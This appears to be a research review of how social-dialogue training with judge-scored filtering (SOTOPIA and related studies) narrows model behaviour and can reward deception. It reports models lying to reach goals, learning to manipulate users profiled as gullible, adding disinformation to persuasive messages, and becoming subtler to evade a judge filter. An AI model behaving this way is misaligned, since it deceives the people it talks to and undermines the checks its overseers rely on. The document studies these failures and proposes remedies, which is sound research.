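A jury of judges could score each episode, and the filter could use the average. Averaging removes errors that differ from judge to judge. If each judge's error has a variance of σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With independent errors, ρ is zero and ten judges reduce the variance to a tenth. With correlated errors, it never falls below ρσ², however many judges take part. The jury is worth as much as

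n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of averaging over juries. Their guarantee that it reduces variance assumes uncorrelated errors, which they call an idealisation, and they add that a jury can't remove a bias that all its members share.

Three studies from 2026 measured how far real judges are from that ideal.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
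|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. *SynthAVE*, which used judges to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

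Juries are still worth using, since the panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members. But if judges of social episodes are as correlated as the judges in these studies, the five judges that agreed about SOTOPIA-RL were equivalent to between two and three independent ones. This figure covers only errors that vary from item to item. If all five judges overrate long, friendly speeches, their average will overrate them too. Nobody has measured how correlated judges' errors are on social episodes. The three judges in Gong, Xu and colleagues' study can't tell us either, because their agreement, as the researchers note, "does not establish agreement with human assessments."

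### Asking people

Only human ratings can detect a bias that all the judges share, and instructions to the judge are a poor substitute for them. Li and colleagues tried several ways of reducing GPT-4's bias towards student models that had learned from its outputs. Using answers that people had already compared, they measured the bias as the rate of errors in the students' favour minus the rate of errors against them. It was 17.8 percentage points at first, 18.3 with a modified prompt, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

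Human ratings cost less than the tiny samples suggest. Wang and colleagues paid American raters $1.50 per conversation. With two raters per conversation and about 20% of the work repeated, a usable pair of ratings costs about $3.60, before bonuses and platform fees. If the difference between the judge's score and people's has a standard deviation of 2 points, rating 100 episodes would measure a model's average gap to within 0.4 points for about $360. Rating all 200 to 400 episodes that self-reinforcement kept would cost roughly $700 to $1,400.

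In an audit, the kept episodes will look overrated even if the judge has no bias, because a filter that picks high scores also picks episodes that scored too high by chance. Unfiltered episodes from the trained model are therefore better for measuring how much the judge overrates it. The kept episodes are more useful for finding which habits the judge overrates. If the judge overrates episodes with long turns, or those that end in vague expressions of goodwill, much more than others, researchers can correct the scores or drop those episodes before training. Rating some discarded episodes as well would reveal good conversations that the judge undervalued.

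## What selection takes out of the data

Filtering by goal score would leave gaps in the training data even if the judge had no bias. It discards most conversations in which a character didn't get what it wanted, and some of those contain behaviour that a model will need.

The data can lose variety at three levels. The lowest is wording, such as how many ways Sam phrases an offer. Above that is conversational strategy, such as whether he bargains, jokes, asks about the obstacle or lets the matter drop. The highest is the kind of outcome, such as agreement, refusal, a postponed decision or a quarrel. A model can stay varied at one level while it narrows at another, for example by agreeing in many different words but never refusing.

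### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose Sam uses two approaches equally often. Asking Mia what keeps her at home scores 6 on average and offering to pay for the trip scores 7, both with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the filter keeps the top fifth of all episodes, Sam asks the question in only 33% of the kept episodes. If the trained model reproduces that mix exactly and the process repeats, the share falls to 19%, 10%, 5% and 2% over the next four rounds. The model has then almost stopped asking, although asking works nearly as well as offering to pay and would work better with some people. The one-point difference could even come from bias in the judge's scoring.

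Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this. In their setup, a model produces K candidates, a curator picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward, and the next model trains on the picks. If K is large, one round changes the probability p(x) of producing x to

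p(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E is the average over the model's current output. A candidate with a reward one unit higher than another's becomes 2.7 times as common relative to it in one round, and 148 times in five. In the limit, everything below the highest reward disappears. The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

where Var is the variance and r_max the highest reward. The guaranteed improvement shrinks as the variance does, so selection uses up the variety that it feeds on.

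Selection preserves variety among candidates that share the highest reward, because they keep their original proportions relative to each other. If asking and paying both always earned a 10, both would remain in the data. In a small sample, though, rare behaviour can disappear by chance. If a kind of reply appears in one in 500 episodes on average and has no effect on the score, there is a 67% chance that none of 200 kept episodes contains it.

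Repeated selection compounds the loss of variety, but this hardly affects *SOTOPIA-π*, which used a single round of self-reinforcement. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a loop in which common outcomes get more of the training signal because the model produces them more often, and so become even more common. Goal scores don't reveal the lost variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a narrowed model's outputs look good one at a time, and that the problem shows only when someone compares many of them.

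### A sale that shouldn't happen

Suppose Mia is selling her car and has a firm offer of $6,000 from a dealer. Sam has $5,000, and anything he pays above that comes out of his rent. Her goal is to get at least $6,000 and his is to pay at most $5,000. No price suits both, so the right outcome is for them to decline the sale. Ten simulated conversations might end like this:

| Ending | Episodes | Sam's goal score | Mia's goal score |
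|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Sale at $5,500 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Sale at $5,000 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

A filter that keeps each character's two best episodes would keep Sam's 10, one of his 6s, and two of Mia's 6s. A filter that requires both characters to score at least 5 in the same conversation would keep only the three sales at $5,500, in which Mia loses $500 and Sam falls short on his rent. Six of the ten conversations ended sensibly, and both filters would remove all of them.

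Filtering removes refusals partly because of how the goals are worded. If Mia's goal were to get $6,000 or keep the car, and Sam's were to avoid spending more than $5,000, both would score highly for walking away. Task writers can keep refusals in the data by specifying when a refusal counts as success.

The filtering rule matters more when only one side should decline. Suppose Sam asks to borrow the car, and Mia's goal is to refuse without offending him. A tactful refusal could earn her a goal score of 10. *SOTOPIA-π* would probably keep her turns, because it ranks each role separately and its both-agents rule usually compares scores from different conversations. But it would discard Sam's turns, including any in which he takes the refusal well. The model would then learn to refuse requests without getting any examples of how to accept a refusal. A rule that averages the two characters'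 scores, like the one Hwang and colleagues use, would tend to discard both sides.

### Giving in or finding better agreements

A Llama model became easier to persuade after it was trained to imitate GPT-4-turbo, which is the clearest sign that social training makes a model too agreeable. When Ma and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the partner, its goal score fell by 0.17 points, but its relationship score rose from 2.49 to 2.78. Imitation alone may have caused this, since the researchers describe no goal filter for the imitated dialogues.

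The human ratings in *SOTOPIA-π* are consistent with the more favorable explanation that Wang and colleagues prefer, that the partner's score rose because the two sides reached better agreements. The last column below gives the tested model's part of the combined score.

| Model talking to GPT-3.5 | Its score | Partner's score | Combined | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.89 | 2.98 | 5.87 | 49% |
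| SR | 3.32 | 4.13 | 7.45 | 45% |
| BC | 3.55 | 4.86 | 8.41 | 42% |
| BC, then SR | 4.29 | 5.55 | 9.84 | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 8.16 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 5.25 | 3.64 | 8.89 | 59% |

Compared with GPT-3.5 talking to itself, the behaviour-cloned model scored 0.53 points lower and its partner scored 0.78 higher, as one would expect from a model that gives in. The final model scored 0.21 points higher than the same baseline and its partner 1.47 higher, so most of the gain went to the partner. Both patterns are tentative because each model had only 28 conversations.

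Tests with outcomes that a program can read off would separate the two explanations.

| Test | A model that gives in | A model that finds better agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling over price alone | Pays more than before training | Pays about the same |
| Dividing items that the two sides value differently | The partner gains what the model loses | The total value rises |
| A car that it shouldn't buy | Buys it | Walks away |
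| A partner with instructions never to concede | Accepts the partner's terms | Proposes a trade or leaves |

There is some evidence that training can widen a model's range of strategies. In the task where one character plans to injure someone, Wang and colleagues also counted how many clearly different alternatives the other character suggested. The untrained model averaged 0.2 per episode, GPT-4 averaged 1.2 and the final model averaged 2.9. There were only nine episodes per model, and the untrained model often barely took part, but the other SOTOPIA training studies have no such count.

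The word and turn counts that Yu and colleagues offer as evidence of SOTOPIA-RL's diversity don't measure variety, because a model that gave the character Mia the same long speech in every dialogue would also do well on them. The turn counts do give one hint about selection, since adding self-reinforcement to behaviour cloning cut the average dialogue from 14.4 turns to 10.8. The characters may have agreed sooner, repeated themselves less or walked out earlier, and counting how the conversations ended would show which.

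### Evidence from other kinds of text

Researchers have measured the loss of variety more carefully in question answering and long documents. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, finetuned two Llama models on answers to the same general questions. One set of answers came from a single Llama model, another from four models of similar size by different developers, and a third from people. They had the original Llama models predict the finetuned models' answers to about 1,500 new questions. The table gives the average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and equals 1 when the prediction is perfect.

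| Source of the training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the output slightly more predictable, even without a filter. Training on answers from four models made it less predictable, but closed only about 9% of the gap between the single source and people. Some of that change may reflect unfamiliar style, because Llama predicts other models' writing less well than its own. But the models trained on four sources also predicted human answers better than those trained on one, which suggests a real benefit.

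Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, followed the loss over six generations. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 long documents, 40 of them became training data for the next generation, and the process repeated. In one version, Mitchell chose the 40 at random. In another, he chose those with the highest entropy rate, a measure of how much new material a text contains per word. He estimated it as

n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ

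where n is the number of words and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier in the document. A repetitive text has long repeated phrases and therefore a low score.

By the sixth generation, documents from the filtered version had 42% more unique three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than those from the random version. The benefit depended heavily on the measure used to select documents. Selecting those with the fewest repeated four-word phrases did not help, and neither did selecting those in which the model was least certain of its next word. Mitchell also cites earlier work in which a filter for linguistically acceptable text made diversity fall faster, because it kept the conventional writing. A goal filter is more like that filter than like Mitchell's, since it also selects for a kind of quality.

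The gains were only in wording. A comparison of meaning showed almost no difference between the versions, and accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test fell from 73% to about 65% in both.

These results probably carry over to the wording of dialogues, since self-reinforcement also trains a model on its own text. They are a poor guide to strategies and outcomes, because counting word sequences can't measure them. SOTOPIA dialogues also differ because they have a second speaker, who adds some variety to each conversation unless the same model plays both parts. Mitchell's estimate uses the first 1,500 words of a text, far more than Sam says in one episode, so researchers would have to combine many episodes to use it.

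Finetuning can make a model's outputs more diverse or less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it moves their diversity towards that of the training examples. If that holds for dialogue, a model trained on varied episodes should stay varied, and how those episodes are selected deserves most of the attention.

### Whose manners the judge prefers

A filter can also remove ways of speaking that the judge undervalues. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers automatically translated 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from mainstream American English into African American Language. The reward models picked the better reply less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average. They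 also scored the translated replies lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language too.

Clumsy translation may explain part of this. On 2,365 pairs of texts with both versions written by people, six reward models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two had no clear preference. The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is therefore mixed, but filtering would magnify even a small bias. If a judge took half a point off every episode in a dialect, and scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, keeping the top fifth would cut the dialect's share from 10% to 7% after one round and to under 2% after five rounds.

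Social norms raise the same concern. The title of *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) states its main finding. If "we'll see" is a polite refusal where Mia lives, a judge that misses this may credit Sam with progress and keep an episode in which he goes on asking. *BiasScope* (2026) mentions a preference for Western values only as an entry in its catalogue of known judge biases. *Jury Duty* (2026), which studied judges of images and text, warns that a judge's cultural leaning passes into the next round of training.

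*JuICE* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges often gave middling scores in languages with little training text. A fixed threshold of 8 would remove most dialogues in such a language. Keeping the top-ranked attempts at each task would retain some, but if all ten attempts scored 5 or 6, the choice among them would be close to random.

None of these studies tested a judge of goal-driven dialogues, and the human ratings in *SOTOPIA-π* can't show whether such a judge would penalize dialect, because all of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The bigger problem may arise before filtering, because if GPT-4 plays every character in mainstream English, the data contains little dialect for a judge to reject.

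### Keeping more of the variety

The quota that *SOTOPIA-π* gives each task doesn't guarantee that any particular outcome stays in the data, as the car example shows. Researchers could add a quota for each kind of ending and keep, say, the two best conversations that end in a sale and the two best that don't. The judge would have to label the endings, which is easier than scoring them. It would also have to rank the conversations without a sale by how well the characters handled them, since their goal scores are all low.

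Using several models adds variety in wording, but Schaffelder and Gatt's results suggest the benefit is small compared with that of human text. Varying the partner may help more with strategy. Ma and colleagues' model scored 7.96 with GPT-4o after SDPO training on replays with a copy of itself, 7.88 after training on replays with GPT-4o, and 8.13 after training on both. The combined set was also larger, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

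Keeping failed conversations in the data helps only if the model learns the right thing from them. SDPO treats conversations with a goal score below 7 as possible examples of what to avoid. In the car task, that would include all six conversations without a sale, and pairing them with conversations that ended in a sale would train the model not to walk away. To avoid this, the examples to copy need to include well-handled refusals.

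A less selective approach is to mix the filtered episodes with a fixed reference set in every round. If half the training data comes from the reference set and 10% of that set ends in a refusal, refusals can never fall below 5% of the training data. However, the model improves more slowly. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, this even mix guarantees only one eighth of the gain over the reference set that a single round on curated data alone guarantees. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to curators with different preferences, and reference data helps stabilise training there too. For social training, human conversations would make a better reference set than unfiltered simulations, which already contain too few misunderstandings and evasive answers.

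Finally, a filter can select for variety as well as score. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) trained a model to design molecules and gave a higher reward to designs that added diversity. For dialogues, a filter could keep the best episode of a task and then, among those that scored almost as well, the one least like it. If the filter compared only wording, it might still keep two episodes that both end with the sale of Mia's car, so it should group episodes by ending before comparing their wording.

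## Goals reached by deception or pressure

Suppose Sam tells Mia that her share of the weekend trip will be $100, although he knows it will be $300. She agrees to come, and the judge gives him a goal score of 9. If a model learns to lie from episodes like this one, that contradicts the fourth premise, which is that copying high-scoring behaviour does not damage qualities the score doesn't measure.

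### How a lie gets through the filter

The argument against the premise has five steps.

1. In some tasks, a character is more likely to reach its goal by lying, because the partner can't check what it says.
2. A model playing such a character sometimes lies.
3. The goal score doesn't depend on how the character succeeded, so a filter keeps a larger share of the dishonest episodes than of the honest ones.
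4. Finetuning trains the model on every turn in the kept episodes, including the lies.
5. The trained model therefore lies more often than it did before.

Say Sam lies about the price in 20% of his episodes, and Mia agrees 60% of the time when he lies and 30% of the time when he is honest. If the filter keeps every episode in which she agrees, a third of the kept episodes contain the lie. If the trained model reproduces that mix and the process repeats, the share rises to 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% over the next four rounds. In each round,

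new odds of lying = old odds × (success rate with the lie / success rate without it)

Nagging becomes more common in the same way if it works more often than asking politely. Crediting single utterances could make the problem worse, because the lie may be what persuades Mia. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can secure a better outcome in a negotiation. Under their goal-only reward, a decisive lie in an episode that scored 9 could receive a reward of 9.

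The filter in *SOTOPIA-π* doesn't use the scores from SOTOPIA's six other dimensions, some of which can penalize these tactics. Nagging should lower the relationship score, and the judge can deduct up to 10 points for a lie under social rules. Even a filter based on the average of all seven dimensions could keep a dialogue in which Sam lies. If lying raises Sam's goal score from 3 to 9, the average falls only if the judge deducts more than 6 points elsewhere.

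The judge must also detect the deception or pressure. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave every model a more lenient social rules score than human raters did on the hard episodes that both rated.

| Model | Social rules, people | Social rules, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | −1.57 | −0.46 |
| SR | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| BC | −0.61 | 0.00 |
| BC, then SR | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
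| GPT-4 | −0.21 | −0.04 |

An average of 0.00 means that GPT-4 found no violation in any of a model's 28 episodes, but people found some in the same conversations. The figures don't show what the violations were, and some may have been rudeness. Pressure should be easier to spot than a lie because it is visible in the transcript, whereas a judge can recognise Sam's false price only if it has the true one.

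### When the goal conflicts with the truth

*AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models lie when honesty would hurt their goal. It used 60 scenarios written for SOTOPIA, with two paraphrases of each. In every scenario, the tested model has a goal and knows an awkward fact that the other character doesn't. In one, the model represents a public health department, and its goal is to win support for a flu vaccination policy while answering a person's questions. In this fictional case, the vaccine doesn't work and causes serious heart problems 5% of the time. The model's instructions include a reason to lie and a reason not to. GPT-4o plays the person, who wants a clear yes or no.

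SOTOPIA's judge scored goal completion in 2,160 episodes. GPT-4o then labelled each episode truthful, a partial lie (leaving out or dodging the awkward fact) or a falsification (stating something untrue). In a sample of 120 episodes, its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 85% of the time.

| Model | Goal score (% of maximum) | Truthful (%) | Partial lie (%) | Falsification (%) |
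|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 40.9 | 52.9 | 6.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.2 | 34.7 | 44.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8 | 30.5 | 38.9 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 73.3 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.9 | 6.5 | 63.4 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.4 | 9.6 | 75.5 | 14.7 |

GPT-3.5 stated falsehoods about five times as often as GPT-4o, but the two models had almost the same goal scores. The scores therefore did not show which model was more honest.

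Because models differ in more than honesty, Su and colleagues also tested how honesty affects the goal score within a single model, by instructing GPT-4o to make honesty its top priority. In scenarios about practical benefits, such as selling something, its statements were truthful much more often and its goal score fell by about 15%. From a starting score of 7.5, that would be a drop of 1.1 points, slightly more than the one-point gap that, in the earlier example of repeated selection, nearly eliminated Sam's question about what keeps Mia at home. In scenarios about reputation or sparing someone's feelings, the score changed much less.

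Ordinary SOTOPIA tasks probably contain far fewer lies than the scenarios Su and colleagues used. They designed every scenario so that honesty would make the goal harder to reach, and they say the results don't represent how models usually behave. When they removed the reason to lie from the benefits scenarios, GPT-4o was truthful 70% of the time, up from 37.5%.

A model can also reach its goal honestly. In one episode, GPT-4o's task was to get tenants to renew their leases in a building that was about to have noisy renovations. It told a noise-sensitive tenant about the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal. Training on filtered episodes can teach a model to do this, but only if the model produces such episodes and they score at least as well as the dishonest ones.

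### Training on simulated approval

Su and colleagues tested existing models without training them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and the researchers had some of the users reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because its prompt described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Filtering the training data with a judge model reduced the harm in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

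The researchers planted this weakness, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find one during training, but not how many real people have it. Similar targeting could happen in SOTOPIA, where a model playing Sam can read about his friend Mia's personality. The model might learn to lie only to characters whose profiles suggest they are trusting. An average over all partners could hide this, so researchers would need to compare results for different characters.

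A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for deception without planting vulnerable users. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people using short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

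El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection finetuning, the model learns to write the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. This resembles self-reinforcement, except that the audience votes instead of a judge scoring, and the model writes a single message instead of holding a dialogue. In the text feedback method, the model also learns to predict what each audience member said about the two messages. El and Zou hoped this would teach it which parts of a message worked.

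They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, using the same kind of simulated audience. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% each trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

| Task | Qwen, rejection finetuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection finetuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.08 | +0.52 | +6.26 | +5.93 |
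| Elections | +2.41 | +3.04 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | +5.44 | +7.51 | +2.82 | +2.43 |

GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. Each cell below gives the percentage of messages with the problem before training, after rejection finetuning, and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 / 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 / 2.41 / 2.60 |
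| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 / 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 / 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 / 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 / 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 / 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 / 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 / 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 / 1.24 / 1.37 |

In nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, the problem became more common with both training methods. The exception is disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common. For example, in a sales pitch for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After rejection finetuning, it wrote of "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

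The paper's abstract reports relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which make the changes sound larger. It also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. In absolute terms, Qwen's social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose from about 23 pitches to 27. By a rough calculation that treats messages as independent, only Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is clearly too large to be due to chance. The other increases are more convincing together than individually.

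The measures are also narrower than their names. A message counts as "disinformation" if it contains a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source. This includes a post that changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but not a false claim without numbers. Populist language, such as a promise to "take back" the country, need not be deceptive.

Models trained with text feedback were slightly better at winning over the audience than those trained with rejection finetuning, beating them in direct contests by an average of 0.2 percentage points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 in social media. But they were no more honest. Averaged over the ten combinations in the table, the rate of problems rose by about the same amount with both methods, 0.95 percentage points with rejection finetuning and 1.02 with text feedback.

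El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a town or the country. The gains in win rate were similar or larger, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% in relative terms and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

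The test with real people used sales pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback. For each of 49 products, 19 people read one pitch by the trained model and one by the untrained model, then said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that persuasiveness learned from simulated people can carry over to real ones.

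The paper's p-value of 0.00016 overstates the statistical evidence because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent. Nineteen people judged each pair of texts, so their answers were probably correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 between answers about the same product would raise the p-value to about 0.02.

The test also can't show that people rewarded deception. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation, so probably only about one of the 49 did. The model must have gained most of its advantage in other ways, perhaps through livelier writing. Deception may therefore be a side effect of learning a more promotional style, in which case filtering out the lies would reduce that advantage only slightly. Comparing the win rates of deceptive and honest pitches would help settle this.

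### Reassuring results from SOTOPIA

Existing safety results for models trained in SOTOPIA are mostly positive. One comes from a *SOTOPIA-π* task in which one character plans to injure someone and the other tries to prevent it. Wang and colleagues ran nine episodes per model and counted how often the would-be attacker said it would go ahead and how many toxic words it used.

| Model playing the attacker | Went ahead with the plan | Toxic words |
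|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 100% | 3.6 |
| SR | 100% | 5.5 |
| BC | 100% | 7.5 |
| BC, then SR | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |

The final model looks much safer than the untrained one. When it played opposite a character planning an attack, it was also more likely to talk that character out of it. This is surprising because an attacker who gives up the plan fails to reach its goal, so filtering by goal score should favour dialogues in which the attacker keeps to the plan.

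But the result depends on very few conversations, and 44% is four out of nine. Wang and colleagues' description suggests that the rates may cover only episodes in which the model took part properly. The untrained model did so in 22% of its episodes as the attacker, so its 100% may come from only two conversations. Self-reinforcement and behaviour cloning alone each left the rate at 100% and increased the number of toxic words, so it is unclear why combining them reduced both. The number of toxic words may have increased partly because the trained models spoke more. The task also tests whether a model will pursue an openly violent goal, so the result is weak evidence of whether it will lie to reach an innocent one.

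Yu and colleagues ran standard safety tests on SOTOPIA-RL. When asked to continue toxic texts, it had a toxicity probability of 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the behaviour-cloned model. With instructions designed to provoke toxic output, the figures were 0.90 and 0.92. Both models answered 86% of a set of commonsense moral questions correctly.

These tests could easily miss manipulation. Williams and colleagues used the same toxicity benchmark on their manipulative models and often found no change from before training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, they found no difference at all. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the models' benchmark scores but didn't make the chatbot therapist much less harmful. Yu and colleagues also warn that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

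SOTOPIA's secret scores, which fall below zero when a character reveals a secret, show a different kind of damage. Every model below except the first was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Secret score, all scenarios | Secret score, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning only) | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Goal | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Relationship | −0.03 | −0.01 |
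| Knowledge | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge (SOTOPIA-RL) | −0.61 | −0.26 |
| The same three, with one counted double | −0.74 to −1.31 | −0.17 to −0.71 |
| The same three, plus believability | −0.08 | −0.07 |

If a typical leak lowers the score by 5 points, a score of −0.61 means the model gave away a secret in about 12% of episodes, compared with 2% for the behaviour-cloned model. Rewarding the goal alone didn't cause the decline, but it appeared in all four models whose reward combined exactly these three dimensions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

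The model may have leaked private information because it learned to trade confidences. Telling Mia something private can bring the characters closer and prompt her to reveal something in return, which would earn rewards for both relationship and knowledge. SOTOPIA-RL's longer turns also gave it more opportunities to say too much. Neither explanation shows why adding believability to the reward prevented the leaks, although the model trained with that reward also scored lower on goals.

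Giving away a secret is almost the opposite of lying, but it is still damage that the training reward did not measure. The judge did detect the leaks, which supports the reply that other dimensions can catch what the goal score misses. But the average of all seven dimensions still rose from 3.55 to 3.94 because better scores elsewhere outweighed the leaks, so researchers who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

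### Vetoes, honesty scores and the partner's interests

The simplest remedy is a veto. The filter drops any episode in which the judge finds a lie, whatever the goal score. If the judge catches a fraction d of the lies and never accuses an honest character, then in each round

new odds of lying = old odds × (1 − d) × (success rate with the lie / success rate without it)

Lying doubles Sam's success rate, so the judge has to catch more than half of his lies to keep them from becoming more common. If lying tripled his success rate, the judge would have to catch more than two thirds. The lies that remain are those the judge misses, so the model could become better at deceiving the judge as well as Mia. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues, who found subtler manipulation after filtering.

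GPT-4's social rules score would be a poor basis for a veto, since GPT-4 deducted nothing in 28 episodes where people deducted several points. A judge given the hidden facts and specific instructions about lying, like the one in *AI-LieDar*, should do better. The researchers would still have to decide how strict to make it. Dropping every episode with any kind of lie would have removed 59% of GPT-4o's episodes in that study and 93% of Llama-3-70B's. If they dropped only falsifications, episodes with partial lies would remain, and the model could learn from them to mislead by omission.

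Some omissions are also legitimate. A buyer can reasonably keep their highest price private, and SOTOPIA deducts points for revealing a secret. But it is not legitimate for a seller to keep quiet about a car's faulty brakes. A useful rule therefore has to specify which facts a character must tell the other side, and these depend on the task.

A second remedy is to score honesty separately and subtract a penalty for deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines task success with such a penalty over the whole conversation. The method can use a judge model to measure deception, and it also tracks what the listener believes. Tracking beliefs could help with statements that are true but misleading. If Sam says "some people are only paying $100", it could show whether Mia now expects to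 pay $100 herself.

The penalty has to be large if the judge misses many lies. If lying raises Sam's goal score from 3 to 9 and the judge catches half of his lies, the penalty for each caught lie must exceed 12 points for honesty to score higher on average. Reinforcement learning can use a penalty of that size, but in filtered finetuning a penalty can at most exclude a dialogue from the training data, and the lies that the judge misses still score 9.

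Su and colleagues suggest combining truthfulness and goal success in a weighted average or plotting them on two axes. The plot is safer for testing because it shows whether a model gained on one measure by losing on the other.

The third remedy is to include the partner's interests in the score, as Hwang and colleagues do when they average both characters' goal scores. This discourages open pressure if Mia ends up with something she didn't want. It can fail when a lie succeeds, because a deceived partner may be happy when the conversation ends. If Mia's goal was to find a cheap weekend away, a judge that reads only the dialogue could give her a 9 as well. The score would need to depend on whether she would still have agreed if she had known the real price. Including her interests also encourages a model to give in, which could become a new fault.

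Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing tasks with facts that a program can check. Sam's instructions could state that each person will pay $300, and Mia's could tell her to ask about the price. A script could then compare the number he gives her with the true one. This would cover only simple lies, but it would not need a judge to measure how often a model tells them before and after training.
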